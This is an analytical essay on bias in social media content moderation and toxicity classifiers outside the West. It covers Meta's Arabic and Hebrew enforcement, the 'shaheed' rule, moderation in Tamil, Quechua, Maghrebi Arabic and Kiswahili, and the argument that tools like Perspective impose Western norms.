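In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian posts and about a rise in antisemitic ones. The Oversight Board then recommended that an outside body check whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR to do this, and Meta describes the work as a rapid review, which it chose over a full impact assessment to get started sooner. BSR interviewed staff and affected people, examined individual cases and looked at Meta's internal data. It found errors of both kinds in both languages, but in different proportions:

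| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | More per user | Fewer per user |
| Violating posts left up | Some, including incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas | More, according to staff and internal documents |
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes | No |
| Human reviewers | Possibly unfamiliar with Palestinian Arabic | Familiar with the language and context, but Meta had lost some of them just before the crisis |

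Having a classifier in only one language could explain much of this pattern. Suppose each language has 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. In one language, a classifier removes 60 of the violating posts and 200 harmless ones. In the other, moderators act only on user complaints, and remove 15 violating posts and 20 harmless ones. The first language has ten times as many wrongful removals, while the second has more than twice as many violating posts left up (85 against 40). This could happen even if the classifier were no worse at Arabic than a similar one would be at Hebrew.

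BSR suspected that the classifiers were worse at Palestinian Arabic than at other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers, who may have misunderstood it. But BSR published no error rates, because Meta's data weren't good enough for formal disclosure. No one knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules, either. Comparing wrongful removals per user adjusts for the number of speakers but not for that share. The report is therefore good evidence that Arabic speakers had more harmless posts removed, but much weaker evidence about how accurate the classifiers were.

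Meta's rules also contributed, because they forbade praise of organisations that the United States lists as terrorist and set especially steep penalties for it. Hamas is on that list and also governed Gaza, so Palestinians discussing their own government risked penalties that Israelis discussing theirs did not.

BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff had intended to treat anyone differently, and called the bias unintentional. Human Rights Watch (2022) and other groups welcomed the report but accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. BSR relied on Meta for its internal data, so its finding can't rule out intent. But the causes it documents would have produced unequal treatment even without intent.

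One of those causes was Meta's list of blocked hashtags. An employee of an outsourcing company added #AlAqsa to it while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta's search then hid the hashtag, which people were using widely to write about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Israeli police had entered the mosque during prayers on 7 May. Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta explained the error the next day. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have prevented this, because a blocklist blocks a word however people use it.

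Many users also noticed that fewer people were seeing their posts. BSR identified several possible reasons, all of which look like censorship from the outside. Some accounts had strikes, including strikes for posts that Meta had removed by mistake, and these stayed in place unless the user appealed. Meta also deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the region, and two technical faults affected Instagram stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May.

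BSR recommended that Meta develop working Hebrew classifiers, send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect, and require its own staff to approve new blocklist terms. Meta (2022) replied that it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech since the crisis. The classifier should catch more abuse in Hebrew, but it will probably also lead to more wrongful removals.

The new classifier's accuracy is disputed. A later press report based on internal documents, reproduced in part by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, alleged that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for its enforcement in Hebrew. Meta said it had several ways of checking accuracy, including Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors. According to the same documents, Meta's policies banned the phrases "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allowed "boycott Arab stores". If that is correct, a classifier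 that followed the policies perfectly would still treat the phrases differently.

### The rule on "shaheed"

The Arabic word "shaheed" offers a better chance to separate the effects of a rule from those of a model, because Meta published its reasoning. The usual English translation is "martyr", but the word is broader. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, an opinion from March 2024, lists many of its uses. It can mean bearing witness, and people use it for soldiers who die for their country, believers who die performing a religious duty, and victims of accidents, natural disasters and terrorist attacks. It is also a first name and a surname, and many other languages have borrowed it.

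Meta keeps a confidential list of dangerous individuals and organisations, based partly on US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. It removed posts that called someone on the list "shaheed", because it treated the word as praise, but allowed people to use it for anyone else. Its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. Each removal counted as a severe strike, which can lead to suspension sooner than an ordinary strike.

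When Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board for advice, it estimated that "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It based this on the views of its policy experts and reviewers, not on a count. Meta accepted that it might be removing a lot of speech that praised nobody, particularly by Arabic speakers. It gave the example of reporters in Pakistan, who use the word for people on Meta's list of dangerous individuals without sharing their ideology. Meta also had no concrete data connecting this use of the word with violence. It had begun reconsidering the rule in 2020 and consulted 44 outside experts and organisations, but had not settled on a replacement.

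The Board gave five examples of posts at risk:

| Post | Did Meta's rule require removal? |
|---|---|
| A government announces the death of a listed person, calling him "shaheed" | Yes |
| A user shares a photo of a protest where placards call a listed person "shaheed" | Yes |
| A human rights defender condemns the execution of a listed person, calling him "shaheed" | Yes |
| A resident complains about the state of a road named after a "shaheed" who is on the list | Yes |
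| A relative calls someone killed by listed attackers "shaheed" and condemns the attackers | No, but a mistake is likely |

The first four removals are the fault of the rule. A classifier that applied the rule perfectly would remove all four posts, and a poor one might miss the complaint about the road. Only the fifth removal would be an error by the model or a reviewer. The Board chose the examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of removal was, and neither the Board nor Meta published figures that do. Meta's own account of the problem was mostly about the rule. The company conceded that it removed harmless posts whenever they combined the word with a listed name.

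The rule and the model also influenced each other. Meta had kept the rule simple partly because neither people nor software can reliably judge a writer's intent across billions of posts. Reviewers' decisions under the rule then helped train the classifiers, which could learn to treat "shaheed" as suspicious even in posts about people who aren't on the list. The Board concluded that the rule led to more wrongful removals of such posts. Meta used an Arabic classifier for the first check but measured accuracy only across its whole policy on dangerous organisations, so the classifier could have had a good average while doing badly on this one word.

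The Board advised Meta to stop treating the word "shaheed" as a violation in itself. Under its proposal, Meta would remove a post that used the word for a listed person if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack Meta has listed. The exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation would still apply to such posts.

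In support, the Board cited a review of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word "shaheed" after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties. But the review could cover only posts still online, and Meta had presumably already removed many that praised Hamas. The review shows what people usually mean by the word, but it is weaker evidence of how often they use it to praise militants.

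Some Board members disagreed with the majority, pointing out that terrorist organisations do use the word to glorify killers, which may help them recruit. Others thought Meta should err on the side of safety without good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals.

Meta tested the proposal on real posts from the countries where the word is common. In July 2024, Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) announced that the company would adopt the proposal in full, because the three signs caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting too much speech. Meta also said it had begun to measure accuracy for different kinds of violation within the policy. But it refused to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language or region, so outsiders can't check how many harmless Arabic posts it still removes.

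### Failures to protect people in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kenya

Missed posts can do far more damage than wrongful removals. Sabadin and colleagues cite two cases in which people used Facebook to stir up hatred during mass violence. In a 2018 assessment commissioned by Facebook, BSR concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. BSR also observed that for many people there, "Facebook is the internet". In 2023, Amnesty International alleged that Meta's moderation systems had failed to respond adequately to posts targeting the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms had amplified those posts.

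The conclusion that Facebook had "not done enough" in Myanmar came from its own consultant, while the charge about Ethiopia came from Amnesty, a campaigning organisation. Neither shows how much a toxicity model was at fault. "Not done enough" could cover the company's staffing and rules as well as its software, and Amnesty's complaint is partly about ranking. A post that a classifier misses does limited harm if only the writer's friends see it, but a ranking system can show it to thousands of strangers because it is attracting attention.

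Sabadin and colleagues stress that Meta's systems served the victims' languages least. This is plausible, but two cases where violence occurred can't show how much difference better detection would have made. A test in Kenya, published by the campaign group Global Witness in July 2022, also points to problems beyond language. According to ARTICLE 19's *Kenya* (2022), Facebook missed advertisements containing hate speech in English as well as in Kiswahili. Better software for Kiswahili alone wouldn't have caught the English ones.

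### Users and moderators in four languages

The most detailed evidence from users comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the organisation's studies of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and the Indigenous Quechua languages of the Andes. The researchers worked with local organisations to survey 562 frequent social media users between April 2024 and March 2025, and also interviewed users, moderators and company staff.

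| Language | Countries | People surveyed | Had posts removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 57.8% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 41.4% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 22.4% |

(The sample sizes for Tamil and Quechua are inferred from the published percentages.) The gap between Tamil and Kiswahili is much too large to be due to chance, though it may partly reflect who answered the survey. Nobody in the West took part, so the figures can't show that these users lose more posts than Americans do. Some of the removals were presumably correct. Kiswahili speakers who had lost posts cited breaking the platform's rules as a main reason, whereas about two-thirds of the Tamil speakers suspected an attempt to silence them. The interviews are more useful than the survey for understanding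 how errors happen.

*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) draws on five focus groups and on interviews with people who included six moderators and six people who had worked on policy, safety or research at large platforms. Moderators in Tunisia and Morocco received posts from anywhere in the Arab world, whatever dialect they spoke. The same word can mean different things even in neighbouring countries. For example, "qar'a" is a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. A TikTok moderator described reviewing about 170 videos a day, with between 20 seconds and a minute for each.

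Automated systems usually check posts first. Researchers told Elswah that these systems work less well on Maghrebi dialects than on standard Arabic. The training data contains too little Arabic written in Latin letters and too few sentences that mix Arabic with French or another language. Companies also hire annotators who don't speak the dialects, and the annotators' mistakes become training labels. BSR suspected this had happened with Palestinian Arabic.

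Many content creators in the region told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid any comment containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people say in prayer and to express joy. This would resemble the #AlAqsa block, but the only evidence is what users noticed. A researcher at a social media company guessed that nobody on the development team had known enough to object. A Moroccan influencer said that her Instagram stories usually got 20,000 views but barely 1,000 when she mentioned Palestine. Instagram may have demoted those stories, or her followers may have been less interested in them.

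In *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (Thakur, 2025), as summarised by Elswah and colleagues, Quechua speakers described both too little moderation and too much. A company representative admitted that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Former moderators said that the rules had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and that some harmful posts stayed up because the offensive terms had no Spanish equivalent. Some users took advantage of this by posting in Quechua what a platform would have removed in Spanish. People who want to abuse Quechua speakers can do the same. Many Quechua speakers also post in Spanish, which may explain why 42% still had posts removed.

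Tamil speakers complained most about caste. Some said that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because their American rules didn't mention caste. Others had reported well-known caste slurs that apparently did break the rules, but received no answer. Platforms would need a new rule to address the first complaint and better enforcement of an existing one to address the second. A policy manager at an American platform said that her team considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only in a crisis or when a government applied pressure. Some moderators reviewed posts in English machine translation without knowing the original language.

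The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024) draws on 23 interviews and a survey of 143 users. Outsourcing companies hired mostly Kenyans to moderate Kiswahili, so Kenyans often judged posts from Tanzania. Automated systems also performed poorly on Sheng, a fast-changing form of Kiswahili popular with young adults. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead relies mainly on human moderators who know each country's usage, but it has only three million users.

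Some of the mismatch comes from using one set of rules everywhere, as Meta, YouTube and X generally do. TikTok varies some of its rules by region. Its moderators said they removed videos about khat, a stimulant plant, if they came from Tanzania but not Kenya, and a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but not Tunisia. They also said they often forgot which rule applied where. Local rules fit local custom better but are harder to enforce, and they can restrict people who want to challenge that custom.

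### Rules and tools since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta loosened its hate-speech rules. It also announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and serious violations, leaving users to report the rest. Removing a post that the new rules allow now counts as a false positive, even if removing it would have been correct in 2024. Relying on user reports reduces wrongful removals but lets more abuse through.

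The effect outside the United States is hard to establish. Most of the Center for Democracy & Technology's research predates the change, but it suggests that some countries will lose more protection than others, because reporting doesn't work equally well everywhere. Tamil speakers were the most likely of the four groups to say that platforms ignored their reports, and about half of the Maghrebi users who had reported something were dissatisfied with the response. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) credits the 2025 changes with reducing mistakes but gives no figures for any country or language.

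Meta is replacing much of its moderation system. In March 2026, it announced AI tools that cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and said the tools could adapt to regional slang and code words (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools are built on large language models and that Meta would cut its use of outside moderation companies. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirmed that deployment had begun, but its extent is less certain. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, says that AI has replaced about half of human moderation on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta aims for more than 90% automation by the end of the year.

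The 98% figure is a share of people and doesn't measure accuracy. A Quechua speaker who also speaks Spanish could count towards it even if the tools understand no Quechua. A system can also cover a language and still judge content in it badly, as the guard models did with Arabic and romanised Hindi. Meta says it compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers and adopts the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. The results Meta published in March concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation. In tests, the AI caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta gave no such results for hate speech or for any individual language.

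The cuts to outside companies affect the people who now review these languages. Meta's contractors have employed moderators for Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili and Quechua in Tunisia, Morocco, Kenya and Peru. Many of the moderators Elswah interviewed described anxiety, depression or insomnia from the work, so cutting these jobs may spare some people harm. But some of these moderators are among the few people in the system who can read the posts, despite the mismatches of dialect. Meta says its own experts will continue to write the rules, train and test the AI, and make the most difficult decisions, including final appeals over disabled accounts, but it doesn't say which languages those experts speak.

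## The argument that deploying such a model imposes Western norms

Even if Meta's new tools interpreted Quechua and Maghrebi Arabic as well as native speakers do, Meta would still be using them to enforce its rules on people who had no part in writing them. Critics of toxicity models object to this as well as to the models' errors. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *NLPositionality* that leaving the biases of language technology uncorrected "risks imposing Western standards on non-Western populations".

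The reasoning behind the warning comes from political philosophy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks which values AI should follow. He starts from what John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that people who think carefully and in good faith still end up with different beliefs about how to live. Even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Anyone who builds a single moral doctrine into AI therefore imposes it on people who disagree, and Gabriel warns that with a powerful technology this could lead to domination.

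Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, call the problem value imposition. It occurs when the values of the place where developers work shape a system that people use worldwide, and those people have little or no room to discuss or contest the values. The paper was mainly criticising research on making AI fair and ethical. Applied to toxicity models, the argument needs four premises:

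1. A toxicity model applies a standard of offence.
2. That standard took shape in the West.
3. The model's scores decide what people elsewhere may say and what abuse they are protected from.
4. Those people had no say in the standard and cannot easily contest it.

Therefore, deploying the model among them imposes a Western standard on them.

Each premise can be more or less true of a particular model in a particular place, so the conclusion is also a matter of degree.

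### Accuracy and imposition

A model could always predict correctly whether most American raters would call a post offensive and still impose American norms. If a social network used it to moderate posts in Kenya, where users could not change it, the network would follow the American judgement whenever Kenyans and Americans would judge a post differently. Developers who tested the model against American labels would still find no errors.

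A model can make many errors without imposing a foreign standard. For example, a small company could build a model for a forum in Nairobi and have local people write the rules and label the comments. If the company had little money, the model might still flag a fifth of the harmless comments and miss half of the abusive ones. The forum's users would have good reason to complain, but about the model's errors rather than a foreign standard.

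An error rate can't show whether a model imposes norms. A model applies a standard only to the extent that its scores follow one, so better accuracy can make the imposition worse. Random scores would cause problems in Kenya, but they wouldn't impose anyone's norms there.

The practical harm of the perfect American model depends on how often Americans and Kenyans disagree. If they agree on 95 posts in 100, the model overrides Kenyan opinion on the other five. But Gabriel's worry about domination extends beyond those five posts, because people can object to rules they can't change even when they agree with them.

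### Missing vocabulary and foreign norms

Many of the best-known errors can't have come from Western norms. Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a high score, though no Western norm holds that "Tamilian" is an insult. Ghosh and colleagues tested a sentence attacking "presstitutes", an Indian term of abuse for journalists that blends "press" and "prostitutes". It scored 0.18, but the same sentence with "prostitutes in the press" scored 0.71. The higher score shows that the insult was already toxic by Perspective's standard, and that the model missed it the first time because it hadn't learned the word.

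Santy and colleagues also use the word "presstitute" in their example. Perspective works better for Carl in the United States than for Aditya in India because it misses terms like this one. They trace the problem to the researchers' background, which may well explain why the training data contained so few Indian insults. But Aditya wants the developers to extend Perspective's standard to Indian vocabulary and doesn't object to the standard itself.

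Rewriting a post in words that the model knows helps separate the two problems. If the new score matches local opinion, the model was missing vocabulary. If it doesn't, the standard itself may be foreign. Suppose a commenter addresses an elderly village leader by his bare first name, and local readers find this deeply insulting. An American rater could understand what the name and the missing title mean and still see nothing wrong. A model that learned from that rater would apply an American norm to the village's posts. Meta's rule on "shaheed", which relied partly on American lists of terrorists, is a real case in which the norm caused much of the harm.

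Some errors fall between the two. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.67 to a prayer asking Allah to have mercy on suffering "muslims", and 0.36 to the same prayer for suffering "people". The West has no norm against praying for Muslims, so the higher score probably arose because many comments in the training text that mentioned Muslims were hostile. If those comments were mostly Western, using the model in Pakistan and India spread a Western prejudice there, which is harmful but isn't the same as imposing a Western standard of offence.

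Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, describe five harms that can follow when AI developed in one culture is used in another. The table applies them to toxicity models:

| Harm | What happens | Example with a toxicity model | Foreign standard involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural barriers | The system works worse for some cultures | It judges romanised Hindi badly | No |
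| Imposing hegemonic classifications | Developers apply their own culture's categories to everyone | Its rules cover race but not caste | Yes |
| Safety gaps | Protections fail because they don't fit the place | It misses a local insult | Usually not |
| Violating cultural values | The system breaks a norm that matters locally | It passes a text that mixes sacred words with obscenities | Yes |
| Cultural erasure | A people's knowledge, history or identity disappears or shrinks to a caricature | Developers use it to filter training text, and harmless writing about a community disappears | Sometimes |

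The paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how common any of these harms are. Its list is useful here mainly because it separates missed insults, which it classes as safety gaps, from imposed categories. Much of the measured evidence about toxicity models concerns missed insults and uneven performance. The charge of imposition depends more on categories and values, which researchers have measured much less.

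### Where the standard came from

The parts of a toxicity model's standard don't all have the same origin. In Perspective's case, the definition of toxicity is the most clearly American part. Rieder and Skop report that, besides the meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, Jigsaw supported its case with a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Jigsaw described the problem as global, but its evidence that abuse keeps people from posting came from the United States.

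The example texts in academic data sets also come disproportionately from a few places. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed hate speech data sets in eight languages and used tweet locations to study three of those languages more closely. English data sets heavily over-represented the United States and Britain relative to where English speakers live and post. Arabic and Spanish data sets also drew disproportionately on a handful of countries, so the imbalance doesn't always favour the West. The share of data sets in English had been falling steadily for several years.

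As for the labels, Jigsaw never documented its annotators, so outsiders can only ask whose judgements the scores resemble. Santy and colleagues tried this with 484 volunteers, who rated 300 English sentences as hate speech or not on a website that then showed them how their answers compared with other people's and an AI system's. The researchers averaged the ratings from each group of countries and calculated their correlation with Perspective's scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none:

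| Where the raters had lived longest | Ratings | Correlation with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 4,025 | 0.33 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.32 |
| African and Islamic countries | 234 | 0.29 |
| Confucian countries | 154 | 0.28 |
| West and South Asia | 116 | 0.20 |
| Orthodox Europe | 139 | 0.18 |
| Catholic Europe | 183 | 0.12 |
| Latin America | 65 | 0.10 |
| Baltic countries | 54 | −0.08 |

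Santy and colleagues conclude that the models and data sets they tested skew Western, but their evidence for this is thin in the case of Perspective. Its scores matched the ratings of English speakers only weakly, and they matched ratings from Catholic Europe less closely than those from the African and Islamic countries or the Confucian ones. Among ethnic groups, white raters matched it least.

The comparison also favours English speakers because they gave about 13 ratings per sentence, while most of the other groups gave fewer than one. An average of 13 ratings contains much less noise than a single rating, and noise lowers a correlation. Given how much the English-speaking raters agreed with one another, their correlation of 0.33 would fall to about 0.22, in the middle of the table, if each sentence had only one rating from them. The same rough correction would lower their correlation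 with the data set's own labels, made mostly by British annotators, from 0.70 to about 0.47, the figure for the Confucian countries.

Defenders of these models can add that Westerners disagree about what is toxic, and that nobody can impose a Western standard if none exists. In the 21-country study, North Americans and Western Europeans disagreed about some of the comments, and Perspective's scores poorly matched the judgments of Australians and New Zealanders.

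Critics can make this argument even if Westerners disagree about what is offensive, because it requires only that a particular group in a particular place settled the definition and that others have to live with it. In Perspective's case, that group was a unit of an American company and its anonymous crowd workers, some of whom may have lived in the Global South. This narrower claim is much easier to defend than one about "the West", but Germans and New Zealanders could also use it to make the same complaint as Kenyans, which some critics may not want.

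### Caste and other missing categories

A model's categories are stronger evidence of Western origins than its scores. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised communities in India. They found that research on fairness in AI focused on race and gender, the two divisions most prominent in American public debate, and often borrowed its concepts from American civil rights law. Of 138 papers at the field's leading conference in 2019 and 2020, only one engaged substantially with a country outside the West.

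Bhatt and colleagues list the social divisions that a fairness test for India would need to cover. They treat caste and region as specific to India, and gender, religion, disability and sexual orientation as divisions that matter everywhere but take local forms. Christians, for example, are a majority in most Western countries but make up 2.3% of India's population, so a model that learned to treat Christianity as the majority religion would misclassify attacks on Indian Christians.

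Leaving a category out of a hate speech policy has the same effect as a rule allowing attacks based on that category. If a policy defines hate speech as an attack on someone's race, religion or gender, then a post calling for landlords to refuse Dalit tenants isn't hate speech under the policy. A model that lets the post through is correct under that definition, so its error rate won't include the post. The system enforces the list as written, whatever the people who wrote it think of caste abuse. The omission needn't reflect a Western belief that such abuse is acceptable, and most Americans who learned what the post meant would presumably condemn it.

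OpenAI's definition of hate already includes caste, but getting a model to recognise caste abuse is harder than adding the word to the list. According to Bhatt and colleagues, India has thousands of caste identities but no authoritative list of them and no equivalent of the American census data that link surnames to race. Sambasivan and colleagues report that surnames, occupations and neighbourhoods can reveal caste, so a comment telling a man that someone with his surname should be cleaning sewers may be caste abuse even if it contains no slur or caste name. They also list "pariah", which began as the name of a caste in southern India, as an everyday slur. English-language newspapers use the word for governments and disgraced bankers, so a model trained on those newspapers would be unlikely to learn to treat it as abuse.

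Newer guard models are filling some of these gaps. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers caste, tension between religious communities and the mixing of languages common on Indian social media. *AfriGuard* (2026) observes that earlier lists of unsafe content weren't designed with Africa in mind, and draws up ten categories of its own. Its sources included OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, an African policy framework and meetings with two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa. Its developers chose these sources and could depart from them, which weakens the charge of imposition. Still, American companies' policies helped shape the categories, and two experts is a small number to consult about a whole continent.

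Local developers don't automatically know about local oppression. Bhatt and colleagues recruited six annotators from different regions of India to identify stereotypes. This worked well for region and religion but gave unreliable results for caste and gender identity, possibly because the annotators knew too little about the groups concerned. Many of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed said that India's AI engineers were mostly men from privileged castes and classes. One legal researcher said that Indian engineers in Silicon Valley didn't question the social order they had grown up in, while their white colleagues didn't understand caste well enough to notice the harm. These experts, chosen for their work with marginalised groups, were describing AI in general, including its use in lending and policing. Even so, their accounts suggest that a model made in Bengaluru could impose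 an upper-caste standard on Dalits without Western involvement.

### Repairs that carry norms of their own

Efforts to make a model fairer can also impose values, which was the main concern of Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues. Word-substitution tests usually assume that swapping one group's name for another's should leave the score unchanged. Hardly anyone would disagree in the case of "Tamilian" and "Californian", but people could disagree about an insult aimed at Brahmins, the highest-ranking caste, and the same insult aimed at Dalits. Someone who believes in equal treatment would want the two to score the same, while someone who thinks the purpose of moderation is to repair historical injustice might want the insult to Dalits to score higher, because it follows centuries of violence against them and exclusion.

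Bhatt and colleagues argue that fairness research draws largely on Western ideas of equality, whereas Indian ideas of fairness are rooted in restoring what some groups have lost. India's system of "reservations" gives historically excluded groups fixed quotas in education and government institutions. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, the quotas range from 30% to 80% depending on the policy, and nearly all their interviewees raised reservations as a possible model for fairness in AI. Neither study applies the idea to toxicity scores, so the example of the two insults extends it. The contrast between India and the United States is also slightly oversimplified, since Indians argue fiercely about reservations and Americans have long argued about affirmative action. But a developer who insists on equal scores has taken a side in those arguments, possibly without noticing.

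The Nigerian ratings that Ghosh and colleagues collected raise a similar difficulty. The words that Nigerians found unexpectedly offensive included "feminist" and "africans" alongside "maggot" and "junkie". The result may be noise, but if some Nigerians do use "feminist" as an insult, an outsider who "corrects" the model's score for the word is overruling local usage. Overruling it may be right, but it can't count as removing an imposed norm.

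### What the scores decide

A toxicity score affects people other than the writer. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues distinguish the people who write a post, the people it addresses, the audience, the people it describes, and the moderators who may have to read it. When a model causes a harmless post to be removed, the writer loses a chance to speak and the audience loses a chance to read it. An attack that the model misses harms the people it addresses or describes, who may never have used the site.

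How much a score affects these people depends on what the site does with it. Perspective returned only a number, and Rieder and Skop stress that the customer's own software determined what happened next. They think this left more leeway than the hidden systems inside social media platforms. If an editor at a Kenyan newspaper reads every flagged comment, Perspective helps choose which comments get attention, but the editor decides what to remove. If the newspaper automatically deletes everything above 0.7, the premise that scores decide what people may say is true there.

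Scores can also have effects outside comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues sorted the papers in their review by how they used Perspective. Leaving aside 18 critiques, 83 tested it or compared other models with it, 50 used it to study online discussion, 61 used it to grade language models and their prompts, and 29 used it to filter training text for language models. Filtering happens before training, so a model never learns from text the filter wrongly removed. Developers who then grade the finished model with the same tool can't detect this loss from the scores.

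A made-up example shows how this works. Two language models each give 1,000 answers. The developers trained one on unfiltered text and the other on text from which they had removed everything that Perspective scored highly. They use Perspective again to grade the answers:

| | Trained on unfiltered text | Trained on filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| English insults, which Perspective flags | 20 | 2 |
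| Hindi insults, which Perspective misses | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless remarks about a community, which Perspective flags | 30 | 3 |
| **Toxic answers according to Perspective** | **50** | **5** |
| **Toxic answers according to a careful reader** | **30** | **12** |

Filtering cut toxicity by 90% as measured by Perspective, but the true reduction was 60%, and every Hindi insult remained. Perspective's scores also counted the loss of 27 harmless remarks about a community as an improvement.

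Researchers also used Perspective to label training data. They turned its scores into yes-or-no labels, often with a threshold of 0.7, trained new toxicity classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers against Perspective or against datasets it had labelled. On such a test, a classifier that corrected Perspective's mistakes would score worse than one that copied them.

These grades depend on which version of the tool is used. Jigsaw has retrained it, and Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring with a later version changed the ranking of the 37 language models in a prominent set of safety and ability tests.

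Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature review, and that they haven't measured the loop's size. They identify speakers of African-American English and LGBTQIA+ people as the groups that lose out from filtering. It is reasonable to expect that filters also removed harmless Indian text that Perspective scored too high, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The loop matters to the argument about imposition because it extends the standard to people who never had a post flagged. A Tamil speaker whose language model avoids writing about Tamils receives no notice and has no decision to appeal.

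### Who had a say

Neither a commenter in Ohio nor one in Chennai had a formal say in Perspective's definition of toxicity, so a lack of consultation can't by itself explain what is special about the non-Western case.

Sambasivan and colleagues argue that much of the world lacks some or all of the indirect ways of objecting that exist in the United States. They point to the American campaign against facial recognition, which led to bans and moratoria, and credit researchers with access to data, a critical press, legislators who understood the technology, and companies that responded to complaints. Their interviewees described redress for Indian users as practically non-existent, and said that companies sometimes recognised a problem only after an activist contacted their staff directly. Few of the examples concern toxicity models, but the Tamil speakers whose reports of caste slurs went unanswered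 had much the same experience.

Perspective was, in some respects, unusually open to criticism. Jigsaw published some of its own failures, and outsiders could send the model test sentences. But mostly researchers used these opportunities. Sambasivan, Bhatt and all their co-authors worked at Google when they wrote their papers, as did two of the four researchers who published the "Tamilian" score, so much of the best-known criticism came from within the company that owned the tool. Google deserves credit for letting them publish it, but the fact that so much of it came from inside the company also suggests that people in India who didn't work there had little influence over the standard.

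One objection to this argument is that nobody imposes anything on a newspaper in Delhi that chooses to install a toxicity model, sets the threshold itself and can stop using the model at any time. Many organisations outside the West have been eager to adopt AI. The objection has real force, because newspapers have always decided which letters to print, and a reader who dislikes the Delhi paper's choices has a complaint against its editor. If the editor tested the model on the paper's own comments and liked the results, the standard is now the editor's as well as Jigsaw's.

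But a firm's consent isn't its users' consent, and it may not be well informed. Perspective's customers couldn't see who had labelled the training data, and the tool's price, speed and famous owner were no evidence that it suited their readers. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in India, where officials and the media tended to see AI as modern and trusted it before anyone had checked it. The argument about imposition is weakest where an independent local site has a real choice of tools, and much stronger on Facebook, where no Kenyan or Indian organisation chose the system for its users.

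### Standards that protect minorities

In some countries, most people would find a man's affectionate post about his husband offensive. A model that followed local opinion perfectly would flag it, so imposing a more permissive foreign standard would protect him by leaving the post up.

Gabriel's general reason for expecting such cases is that people have preferences about how others behave, even in private, and some want others harmed. A system that satisfies those preferences can restrict others' freedom. He also rejects the idea that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how AI works there, and concludes that developers may have to build in limits on oppressive practices, even those that most people support. He considers human rights the leading candidate for the source of these limits.

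This doesn't refute the argument about imposition, because the permissive model still overrides the majority's standard and the majority still had no say in it. But the example shows that imposing a standard can sometimes be justified, so a deployment isn't necessarily wrong because it imposes one. It also shows a problem with talking about what "Kenya" or "India" wants. The man had no more influence over the local standard than over the foreign one, and he might well choose the foreign one if he could. Similarly, a California company's rule against caste abuse may be exactly what Dalit campaigners have asked for.

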